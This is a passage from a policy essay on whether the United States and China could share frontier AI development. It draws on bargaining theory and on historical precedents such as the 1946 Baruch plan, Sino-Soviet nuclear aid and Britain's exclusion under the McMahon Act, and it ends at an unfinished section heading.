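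The order and size of the steps also matter. States often bargain over things that are sources of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because its leaders thought he would use them to press for more. In a model that Powell takes from Fearon, two states bargain over land that affects who would win a war. If each small piece changes the odds only slightly, the states keep making small concessions and never fight. If one piece changes the odds sharply enough, as a mountain pass might, the bargaining can collapse. Handing over model weights is more like ceding the mountain pass, because the rival gets the whole model at once. With chips, the leader can send them in batches and stop after any batch.

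### The arguments for sharing

A leader that refuses to share has a commitment problem of its own. It cannot convincingly promise never to exploit an overwhelming advantage, so the trailing state may attack before the advantage is complete. Fearon mentions that a rising state may do well to avert such an attack by giving away some of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

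Goldstein and Salib rely on this danger. They argue that an attack may be the trailing state's last hope of avoiding permanent military inferiority, although they acknowledge a dispute over whether it could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war. They also don't think the two countries would agree to give up advanced AI, because a government that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines and wealth it might have produced. If the leader shares its models instead, both countries get these benefits and the balance of power stays roughly the same. They want a joint laboratory to do the sharing because a leader that had only promised to share could hold back its best model.

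Goldstein and Salib call sharing a model "effectively free", but although copying the file takes almost nothing, the leader also loses its lead. They acknowledge that peace would require each country to give up its chance of ruling the world. For the leader in the example, accepting an even position means going from 74 to 50, before counting the risk of disaster. Their argument is therefore strongest if the leader thinks an attack is likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and also finds a significant risk of attack. Fearon is more cautious about preventive motives in general, and thinks they probably make war more likely in combination with other causes.

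In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions behind the case for an American race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that if both are true, racing is a bad idea.

The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to strike at data centres or chip factories before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing. The leader might keep its progress secret, but a project of this size is very hard to hide. Or the rival might think it can still win, but then it is close behind and the leader has no time to spare for safety. The rival can also keep up if it can steal the leader's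 work by spying, and if it can't, it will be more tempted to attack.

Their other two dangers would remain even if nobody attacked. An advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved too quickly for others to catch up, and an AI improving that quickly would also be hardest to control. If people did keep control of it, the few in command would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive such a concentration of power.

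They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each does best by copying the other, so each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. That confidence may be especially hard for the trailing state to reach. If they are right, Snidal's result suggests that relative gains matter less than they would in a prisoner's dilemma. But their conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that valued a decisive lead at 12 would want to race even if its rival held back, and the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

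*The Manhattan Trap* also argues for not building superintelligence, which is different from building it together. A joint project should reduce the danger of war between its members, and could reduce the danger of losing control of the AI if it gave researchers more time. It would do less to prevent the concentration of power, because a small group would still control a very powerful system.

These arguments depend on fear. In the Forethought proposal, MacAskill adds more ordinary reasons for the United States to share. Partners could share the cost and contribute scientists, and American researchers who would refuse to work on a purely national project might join an international one. The United States would get priority access to the newest chips. Partners could also make threats. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that chip factories need, or several countries could close their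 markets to American AI or start a rival programme. The most extreme threats are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

MacAskill designed this mixture for a project with American allies, and much of it does not carry over to China. The allies control the key steps in making chips, and one inducement is that they might sell the most advanced chips only to the American-led project, so the United States would gain partly because China was shut out. China could offer money, researchers and a large market. It also has some economic leverage, since by May 2025 it had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths in response to American controls, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Its strongest threat would still be the one Goldstein and Salib describe, an attack on a leader that is about to pull away.

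Whether these arguments persuade American leaders depends on how powerful they expect AI to become. MacAskill considers two scenarios. In the first, the American political elite thinks AI will matter about as much as electricity, flight or the internet. Sharing the cost is then one of the more persuasive arguments, and extreme threats are not very believable. In the second, the elite takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and the economy might double in size every year. Other countries might then do almost anything to avoid being left behind, and the United States would give up much more for a good outcome. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second scenario, but that the first scenario, or something close to it, is more likely to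 occur.

The second scenario could also make American leaders keener to win, because believing that AI will be enormously powerful makes winning seem more valuable as well as disaster more frightening. That belief favours pooling only if leaders also think racing is much more dangerous than building AI together.

### The arguments for keeping the lead

A decisive lead may be worth the risk of losing control of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a realist state, as they model it, would choose to build it. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance of China building superintelligence instead if it holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so it prefers the 10 per cent risk. They answer that a reliable agreement would remove the reason to go ahead. But the United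 States would need to be confident in that agreement before it gave up its lead.

A comfortable lead might also make AI development safer. MacAskill wants an international project to be well ahead of its competitors so that it can slow down at the critical moment, and thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. A national project with the same lead could also slow down. If the leader could cut its own risk to 5 per cent this way, pooling would offer no safety benefit and the surplus in the example would disappear. Katzke and Futerman reply that a lead long enough to allow a pause may also be long enough to provoke an attack. Which effect is larger depends on how much Beijing can see and how it interprets an American pause.

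Another argument is that other countries would be safer if democracies led. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". MacAskill also prefers democratic control, because he expects it to lead to more moral reflection, compromise and trade than authoritarian control. This is a serious objection to giving the Chinese government half of a joint project. In the example, anyone who accepts this objection will count part of China's share as a loss, as a state concerned with relative gains does.

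But an American lead would not guarantee democratic control. MacAskill worries that a country that alone controlled superintelligence could slide into dictatorship, and he wants allies involved so that they can insist on checks. This is a reason to share the lead with other democracies, but a weak one for sharing it with China. The argument also would not reassure Beijing, because Amodei's phrase describes the military inferiority that Chinese leaders would have most reason to prevent.

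The last objection is that sharing cannot be undone. The United States can share its models later if it waits, but it cannot take back weights that China has copied or methods that Chinese researchers have learned. If the joint project then fails, or the danger turns out to have been small, the United States will still have lost its lead. A cautious government will therefore want to wait until it knows more, or to hand over its technology in stages, as the United States proposed to do with its atomic weapons in 1946.

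Some supporters of an American lead would wait for a different reason. They want to isolate their adversaries first and offer them a place later, when the offer would be hard to refuse. Belfield likewise leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of an American-led partnership. In the example, if the leader's chance of winning rose from 80 to 95 per cent, it could demand a share of 81.5 instead of 70.1, and the rival would settle for 13.3.

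However, the rival can make the same calculation and has reason to act before its position gets that bad. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where American companies have their best chips made, if it thought those companies were close to AGI. Waiting also helps the leading state only if its lead lasts. If Chinese developers catch up on their own, as they briefly seemed to have done with Kimi K3 in July, the United States will have much less to offer in a deal.

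## What rival states have pooled before, and what they kept to themselves

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to put them and the industry behind them under international control if every other country agreed not to build any. The Soviet Union refused. The two rivals later flew a joint space mission and measured each other's nuclear explosions, but they never developed a major weapon together.

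### The American offer of 1946

In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the UN should set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the Americans needed a plan to present to it. The State Department gave the work to a committee under Dean Acheson, its second most senior official. Acheson relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the former head of a public power company. One was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

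The consultants did not think inspectors alone could stop a government from cheating. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still have power stations and research reactors, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or altered so that nobody could easily turn it into a weapon. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the Authority would also spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would be left with everything if the Authority collapsed. The proposed MAGIC consortium for AI follows much the same logic, but would put its work in one place.

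In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants acknowledged that once the plan was fully working, "nearly all the factors" behind America's favoured position would be gone. To soften this, they proposed that the United States hand over its materials and plants in stages, with the bombs last. They did not specify when the country would stop making bombs, or whether the Authority would destroy the existing ones. They also put too much hope in denaturing, which other scientists soon criticised as impractical and which never worked as the consultants expected.

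President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and made his own changes.

Baruch's best-known change concerned punishment. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted penalties that no great power could block, although the UN Charter gave each of the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto. In his speech of 14 June, published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

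Baruch also made the order of the steps more favourable to the United States. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had already left giving up the bombs until last, and Baruch specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the controls were working and the punishments were in place. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that he also put a survey of Soviet resources at the start. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits before the Americans gave up anything comparable, and the United States could then walk away having given up little.

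Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, told him that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Sharing in stages protects the leading state, but its rival has to worry that the leader will stop as soon as it has what it wants.

### The Soviet reply

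Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. At the time, only the United States had any to destroy. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet position moved somewhat in the autumn, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose any kind of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but it would operate within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By then his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had attacked Baruch's plan before the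 UN General Assembly as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

At the end of December the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

### Whether the offer was sincere

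Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the Acheson-Lilienthal report was sincere and that its drafters thought the plan could work. Early in 1946 Truman was interested enough to let a version of it become policy, but by the middle of the year he had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Baruch was weakly committed at best. He and his advisers believed they were offering as much as the United States safely could, and they preferred no deal to a more generous one because they expected the country to stay ahead for decades.

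That expectation was badly wrong, and secrecy helped to protect it from scrutiny. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years. He was relying partly on an American effort to corner the world's supply of good uranium ore. He treated that effort as a state secret, so few people could question his reasoning. Two senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had written in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

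In January 1946 American war planners assumed that they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. A government that overestimates its lead and how long it will last will demand too much in return for sharing its technology. American leaders could repeat the mistake with AI, especially if the best models are secret and only a few officials and executives know what those models can do.

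Stalin was no more sincere. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his diplomats used the talks partly to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the Soviet side hoped to learn about the American programme. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. This is a late recollection from one side, but it fits the orders Stalin gave at the time.

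### Whether other terms could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. Better terms on any one point would probably have changed little.

Baruch's demand to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violations would have been the easiest point to concede. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had made the demand central to his case, and he had told the American public so often that it was vital that he had little room to give way.

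The order of the steps was harder to settle. A State Department plan from December 1945 would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. Overlapping stages might have divided the risk more evenly, but only the United States had bombs. If the Americans disarmed first, they would lose what they saw as their main defence of Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. If they disarmed last, the Soviet Union would have to stop its own programme and trust the Americans to follow.

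The United States and the Soviet Union may never have been able to agree on inspection. Any scheme open enough to convince Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have shown American planners which sites to bomb. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear this, because several American generals and well-known commentators wanted to attack before it had an atomic weapon. One obstacle was that military planners did not know where the targets were.

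Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States and the Soviet Union could have reached an agreement only in very different circumstances. It might have been possible if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior position, perhaps had Stalin died in 1945, if the two countries had had fewer quarrels in Europe and Asia, or if their leaders had been far more afraid of an arms race. Rough military parity would also have helped by making a symmetrical bargain easier to find. They caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

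The United States and China are closer to parity in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, when only the United States had them. They also know more about each other. But other differences make a deal harder now. Unlike the bomb, the best AI models belong to private companies rather than governments. Loss of control over AI has also not caused a catastrophe on the scale of Hiroshima, which everyone knew about in 1946. Finally, once a state has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more of them add little, which probably made it easier for Washington and Moscow to accept limits later. There is no obvious point at which a country has enough AI, and if more AI always brings more power, neither side will have a similar reason to accept limits.

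### What rivals did share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. They may face a danger that neither can manage alone, want to avoid an accidental war, or want to share a cost that is too large for one country. Sometimes the country that is ahead is safer if its rival also has a particular device.

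| Case | Partners | Military value at the time | What they held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | United States, Soviet Union | Low for the docking system, high for the rockets | Rocket designs, spy satellites, military space stations |
| Reagan's missile defence offer, 1980s | United States to the Soviet Union | Potentially very high | Everything; the offer came to nothing |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | United States, Soviet Union | High; both explosions were nuclear weapon tests | Warhead designs |
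| International Space Station, agreement of 1998 | United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, European states | Low for the station, high for the rockets | Rocket designs; each partner controls its own modules |
| ITER fusion reactor, agreement of 2006 | European Union, United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea | Low | Weapons research; members also keep their own fusion programmes |
| US-China science agreement, renewed in 2024 | United States, China | Low; basic research only | AI and other sensitive technologies |

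In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit, and the crews visited each other. Their engineers had agreed on a docking mechanism, and the Americans had built an airlock because the two cabins had different air. Each country built and launched its own ship, so the two sides needed to understand how the ships connected but very little about the rest of each other's ship.

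The International Space Station is a much larger version of that arrangement, and its partners depend more on each other. Between 2011 and 2020 the United States could not launch its own astronauts and bought seats on Soyuz. The partnership has also outlasted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. However, the United States invited Russia to join in 1993, when Russia was weak, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. The United States has not made China the same offer, and US law bars NASA from most direct work with China.

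ITER shows how a technology's military importance can change. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all kept their early work on fusion reactors secret. They published most of it in 1958, after their scientists had found that a working reactor was a long way off. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed international work on fusion in 1985, and seven members signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006. The members mostly contribute parts made by their own industries, so each gains experience in making the technology. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on course to overtake it. That makes it an awkward precedent for Goldstein and Salib's joint AI laboratory, which would keep its members loyal by staying ahead of everybody else.

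The Joint Verification Experiment came closest to the weapons themselves. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 they still had not ratified it, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada and measured an American test. A month later American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Both teams recorded the shock wave moving through the rock, which let them work out the size of the explosion without learning how the warhead worked. The two governments could therefore share a method of measurement while keeping their warhead designs secret. The treaty came into force in 1990.

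Reagan was willing to go much further. In 1983 he announced a programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles, and he repeatedly offered to share it with the Soviet Union once it worked. When he raised this at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even sell his country oil-drilling equipment or machines for dairies. Reagan was probably sincere, but a later president would have had to keep the promise. By then the United States might have had a working shield and much less reason to fear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory is meant to avoid this weakness.

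The science agreement is the most recent case and the only one between the United States and China alone. It is the two governments' main agreement on scientific cooperation. They first signed it in 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. They let it lapse in August 2024, then extended it that December for another five years in a narrower form. It now covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. The US government counts AI among these technologies, so the agreement excludes the subject of a joint project.

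### Rivals that shared something important

These cases suggest that rivals pool what matters little and keep the rest to themselves, but there are exceptions, some involving serious military technology.

From the mid-1920s until 1933, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly ran a flying school, a tank school and a poison gas testing site on Soviet territory. Germany and Russia had been at war less than ten years before, and their political systems were opposed. But the peace treaty of 1919 barred Germany from having military aircraft, tanks or poison gas, and the Soviet army wanted German expertise. Their shared hostility to the powers that had won the war was enough to make them partners. Hitler's rise ended the arrangement, and in 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

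France and West Germany went further in 1951, when they and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Those industries had armed France and Germany in two world wars, and the French government said it wanted to make another war between them materially impossible. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for a joint AI project, because former enemies gave up sole control over a source of military power, and the arrangement lasted. But West Germany had lost the last war and was still partly under Allied control, and both countries feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection.

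Argentina and Brazil had each secretly developed ways to enrich uranium. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear plants. By then elected governments had replaced the military ones, and neither country had a bomb to surrender. Even so, Brazil later screened parts of its centrifuges from international inspectors.

Bucknall and colleagues also cite permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for them in the early 1960s, one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

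AI research used to be fairly open between the United States and China. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there published a way to build much deeper neural networks, which greatly advanced the field. American and Chinese researchers still work together more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The two governments became much more guarded once they saw AI as a source of national power. Governments opened up fusion research, by contrast, after their hopes for it had faded.

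Whether rivals pool a technology depends on their relations with other countries as well as its military value. Germany and the Soviet Union shared weapons research because both feared other countries more than each other. France and West Germany pooled their coal and steel industries after Germany's defeat, when the United States was protecting both. The United States and China have no stronger country to fear and no common protector. Fear of losing control over AI might take the place of a common enemy, but only if both leaderships felt it strongly.

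None of these exceptions involved the two strongest states of the day jointly developing the technology they were competing over, but such states have seldom tried. Apart from the offers of 1946 and the 1980s, the clearest attempt came in 1992, when Boris Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States build a missile defence together. The idea faded within about a year. Three failures are weak evidence that success is impossible, since if every attempt had a one-in-four chance, all three would still fail about 42 per cent of the time. They are better evidence of what goes wrong. In 1946 and the 1980s, the trailing state did not believe that the leader would eventually hand over its advantage.

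### What rivals could share in AI

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rival states could do together without helping each other build more dangerous systems. They consider four risks. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own country. It might expose other national secrets, such as weak points in digital infrastructure. A partner might also use its access to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

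The paper then assesses these risks in four areas of research and concludes that verification and protocols would be easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. This is the reasoned judgment of a group of specialists, who did not test it on real projects. The paper leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area for later research.

Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Measuring compute better does not make anyone's model more capable. One danger is that an inspector in a data centre may learn what hardware it contains and how its owners protect it. Another is that a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools that would let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

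Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. They mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them together reveals little. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what a government should report and to whom. The new US-China incident channel still lacks such a definition, so this is an obvious place to begin.

Infrastructure is harder to share because it has many uses. Scientists could use a shared computing cluster to study how to keep AI under control, but somebody could also use it to train a dangerous model. Simpler tools, such as general software for running tests, carry much less risk.

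Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are risky to share for a different reason. Testing whether a model is dangerous means getting the best possible performance out of it, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, models did much better on many tasks when researchers told them to think step by step, and some developers now include that instruction by default. A test of hacking skills may also reveal what its designers know about breaking into networks. If Bucknall and colleagues are right, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is in one of the more difficult areas for cooperation. They do not advise against it, though, and they see less risk in sharing tests for false or biased answers, or in work on making tests more reliable.

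A joint project to build frontier AI would run all of these risks at once. It would need shared compute, and its purpose would be to produce more capable models, which is a side effect to avoid in safety research. The case for sharing safety research therefore does not apply to sharing development.

The 1988 experiment could be a model for a more modest project. Each country could train a small model in one of its own data centres while engineers from the other measured the compute with instruments both sides had examined. Neither would have to share model weights or explain its training methods. The technology is not ready, since Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware methods for checking compute as still at an early stage, and they would have to withstand tampering. The scientists in 1988 also had a 150-kiloton limit to measure against. The United States and China have not agreed on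 a limit for training, so their engineers could practise measuring compute but would have no rule to enforce.

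## Whether a trailing power would accept a junior place

A leader that is clearly ahead will accept only an unequal split, such as the 72 to 28 in the earlier example. The trailing state should accept this split too, because any share above 24.6 is better for it than racing. But it would collect its 28 only after the joint project had succeeded, and by then the leader might prefer to keep everything.

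### How much trust a junior place needs

If the leader breaks its promise, for instance by cutting its partner off once the best model is ready, the trailing state gets 10, like the loser of a race. If p is the chance that the leader keeps its promise, joining is worth 0.95 × (28p + 10(1 − p)) to the trailing state. A race with a 10 per cent risk of disaster is worth 23.4 to it, so it should join only if p is at least 0.81. If the race risk is 40 per cent, racing is worth only 15.6, so a p of 0.36 is enough.

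| Assumptions | Promised share | Result if the leader breaks its promise | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race risk 10% | 28 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Same, with the leader's most generous offer | 29.9 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Same as the first row, but the trailing state keeps more after a betrayal | 28 | 20 | 0.58 |
| Race risk 10%, two states level | 50 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Race risk 40% | 28 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Race risk 40%, even split | 50 | 10 | 0.16 |

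Offering the trailing state a bigger share does little to solve the problem. At a 10 per cent race risk, the leader will not offer more than 29.9, and the trailing state would still have to be 74 per cent sure of getting it. The resources the trailing state could keep after a betrayal matter more. If it had enough chips and trained people left to be sure of 20, it would need to be only 58 per cent sure of getting its share. Fear of the race helps most, because it lowers the trust the trailing state needs and makes the leader willing to offer an even split.

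The calculation leaves out pride. A government may refuse a junior place even if it would benefit from accepting. It may also refuse an equal place, as Mao Zedong did in 1958, because it suspects that the other state would really be in control.

### China as the Soviet Union's junior partner

In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build an atomic bomb. It promised a teaching model with blueprints, and equipment for enriching uranium. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, trace the promise mainly to the domestic troubles of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had just defeated rivals in his own party and wanted to repay Mao for backing him. Moscow still held a good deal back. Soviet specialists could each lecture only on their own part of a 1951 bomb design, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led the Chinese side of the negotiations, concluded that the Soviets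 meant to stay well ahead.

China also wanted nuclear submarines. Premier Zhou Enlai asked Moscow for help with them in the spring of 1958, according to Sinica's *This Week in China's History*, and in July the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, responded by proposing a joint fleet. Mao told him the next day that he had been too angry to sleep. According to the Chinese record, *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin*, Mao understood the proposal to mean that each country would own half. He asked whether the Soviets would also like half of China's army, industry and schools, and withdrew the request for submarines.

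Mao was not upset by the size of the share, since half is far more than 28 per cent. He said that Soviet leaders had never trusted the Chinese, and he recalled the jointly owned companies that Stalin had pressed on China. He was still willing to take Soviet advisers and, in wartime, to open Chinese ports to the Soviet navy if Chinese forces could use Vladivostok. But he would not accept "even one tiny condition" on Soviet help with submarines in peacetime.

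Mao may have misunderstood the offer. Khrushchev flew to Beijing at the end of the month and, according to a transcript published by the Wilson Center, asked him how he could think the Soviet Union would treat China that way. Even a misunderstanding would be informative, because Mao's past experience made the worst reading of the offer plausible.

Moscow soon broke its promise to supply a model bomb. In August 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war. Soviet officials stalled by asking the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the bomb, then saying it was not secure enough. In June 1959 Moscow suspended the delivery, saying it might upset talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960, when only nine of 30 promised industrial projects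 were complete.

Chinese officials named their own bomb project "596", after the year and month of the Soviet letter. They expected to need eight years but tested a bomb in a little over five. Shen and Xia think that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the programme considerably but may have strengthened Mao's resolve. They also argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. China therefore gained from being a junior partner even though the Soviets broke their main promise, because it kept the reactor, the half-built plants and the engineers they had trained. A trailing state could reasonably join an AI project for what it would learn before the partnership broke down, though the leader can see that too.

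### Galileo and the space station

China has since paid for one junior place and asked for another. In October 2003 it agreed to put €200 million into Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) left the most sensitive parts, including the encrypted service for governments and the system's critical controls, for a separate agreement. China joined the body managing Galileo's development a year later, and €70 million of its money was for that phase, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*.

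By 2007 the Europeans had shut China out of major decisions about Galileo. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* attributes this to security concerns and the collapse of a plan to pay for the system partly with private money. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," a representative of China's main state-owned space contractor said later. China kept developing its own system, BeiDou, and planned to broadcast on a frequency that Europe wanted for its encrypted service. It completed a global BeiDou network in 2020.

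China was already developing BeiDou when it signed the 2003 agreement, which mentioned the system by name and acknowledged the "advanced state" of China's work on satellite navigation, so Europe probably did not drive China to build it. China kept its own programme going while it paid into Europe's. When it lost its place in Galileo, it lost some money and prestige but was not left without a navigation system.

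China's space station has a similar history. In October 2007 a Chinese vice minister said that China hoped to become the 17th country in the International Space Station, as Beijing Review's *China Hopes to Join International Space Station Project* (2007) reported. The partners never admitted China. It launched the core of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and added two more modules in 2022, according to The Planetary Society's *Tiangong, China's space station*. But a permanent station had been a goal of China's human spaceflight programme since 1992, as CSIS's *What's Driving China's Race to Build a Space Station?* explains, so exclusion was not the original reason for building one. Exclusion did give China a reason to start its own partnership, and in 2018 it invited every UN member to use the station.

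These two cases suggest that Chinese leaders will sometimes accept a minor role. Both were civilian projects with many partners, and China joined when it was well behind and did not have to give up a national programme. MAGIC and the Forethought proposal would require a much larger concession, because they would ban frontier training outside the joint project.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain's experience is more worrying because its closest ally let it down. In 1941 British scientists were ahead in research on an atomic bomb, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how the British showed little interest. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". A year later Britain had neither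 the steel nor the skilled workers to build even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge called its early research "a dwindling asset".

Britain then joined as the junior partner under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which barred either country from using the bomb without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt also promised Churchill full collaboration after the war, but he told nobody in his government. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies. A later American government paper, published by the Office of the Historian, described the Quebec Agreement's only purpose as finishing the bomb as early as possible for the two countries' safety in wartime. On that reading, the United States had met its obligations under the agreement.

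In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Britain could not afford one, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." *What's the Context?* (2022), an article by British government historians, traces the remark to an official's later recollection. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952. Britain and the United States resumed full nuclear cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had built its own weapons and Soviet satellites had alarmed Washington.

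China would have to trust future Congresses and presidents as well as the president who signed the deal. Roosevelt's successors ignored a promise to Britain that he had kept secret, and a published treaty would be harder to ignore. But Britain was a wartime ally that shared a language and scientists with the United States, and it still lost its place within three years of the Quebec Agreement.

All these partnerships broke down or never began, so they are not evidence of how often a leader keeps its word. Japan and Canada have been junior partners in the International Space Station for decades without being expelled. Still, Chinese officials are more likely to remember 1960 and 2007 than Canada's experience.

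### What a junior offer might look like

MacAskill's plan for American allies is the most detailed example of an offer of a junior place. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent, an average of less than 2 per cent each. The plan would give them some protection against American betrayal, including switches that let each founder's leaders shut down the project's data centres.

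US allies might well accept a junior place. If American companies or the US government built AGI alone, other countries would have almost no say over it and at worst could lose all their power. MacAskill suggests that the smaller democracies agree on a common position before they approach Washington, which is sensible given what happened to Britain on its own.

China could join later by buying votes from the 23 per cent set aside for members outside the founding group. Even if it bought all of them, its partners would hold the other 77 per cent and could outvote it on everything, since major decisions need only two thirds of the votes. China would also have no shutdown switch, so it would have less protection than New Zealand and would have to rely on American goodwill.

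India would get a very small say. MacAskill would reserve 10 per cent for all countries that stop training frontier models, with half of that divided according to population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 of a percentage point for its population. In the trust calculation, a state with almost no chance of winning the race loses little by accepting, so India might take the offer for the cheap access to AI it brings. But it may not want to depend on the project for long. India pledged €300 million to Galileo in the same week as China, according to Down To Earth's *The stakes just got higher*, and later built a regional navigation system of its own.

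Russia has already chosen a different group: WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation. It was among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in July, *AI should not be a 'solo performance' but 'symphony of global collaboration'* (2026) reports. Moscow may find it easier to accept a junior place under Beijing than under Washington.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say about equality

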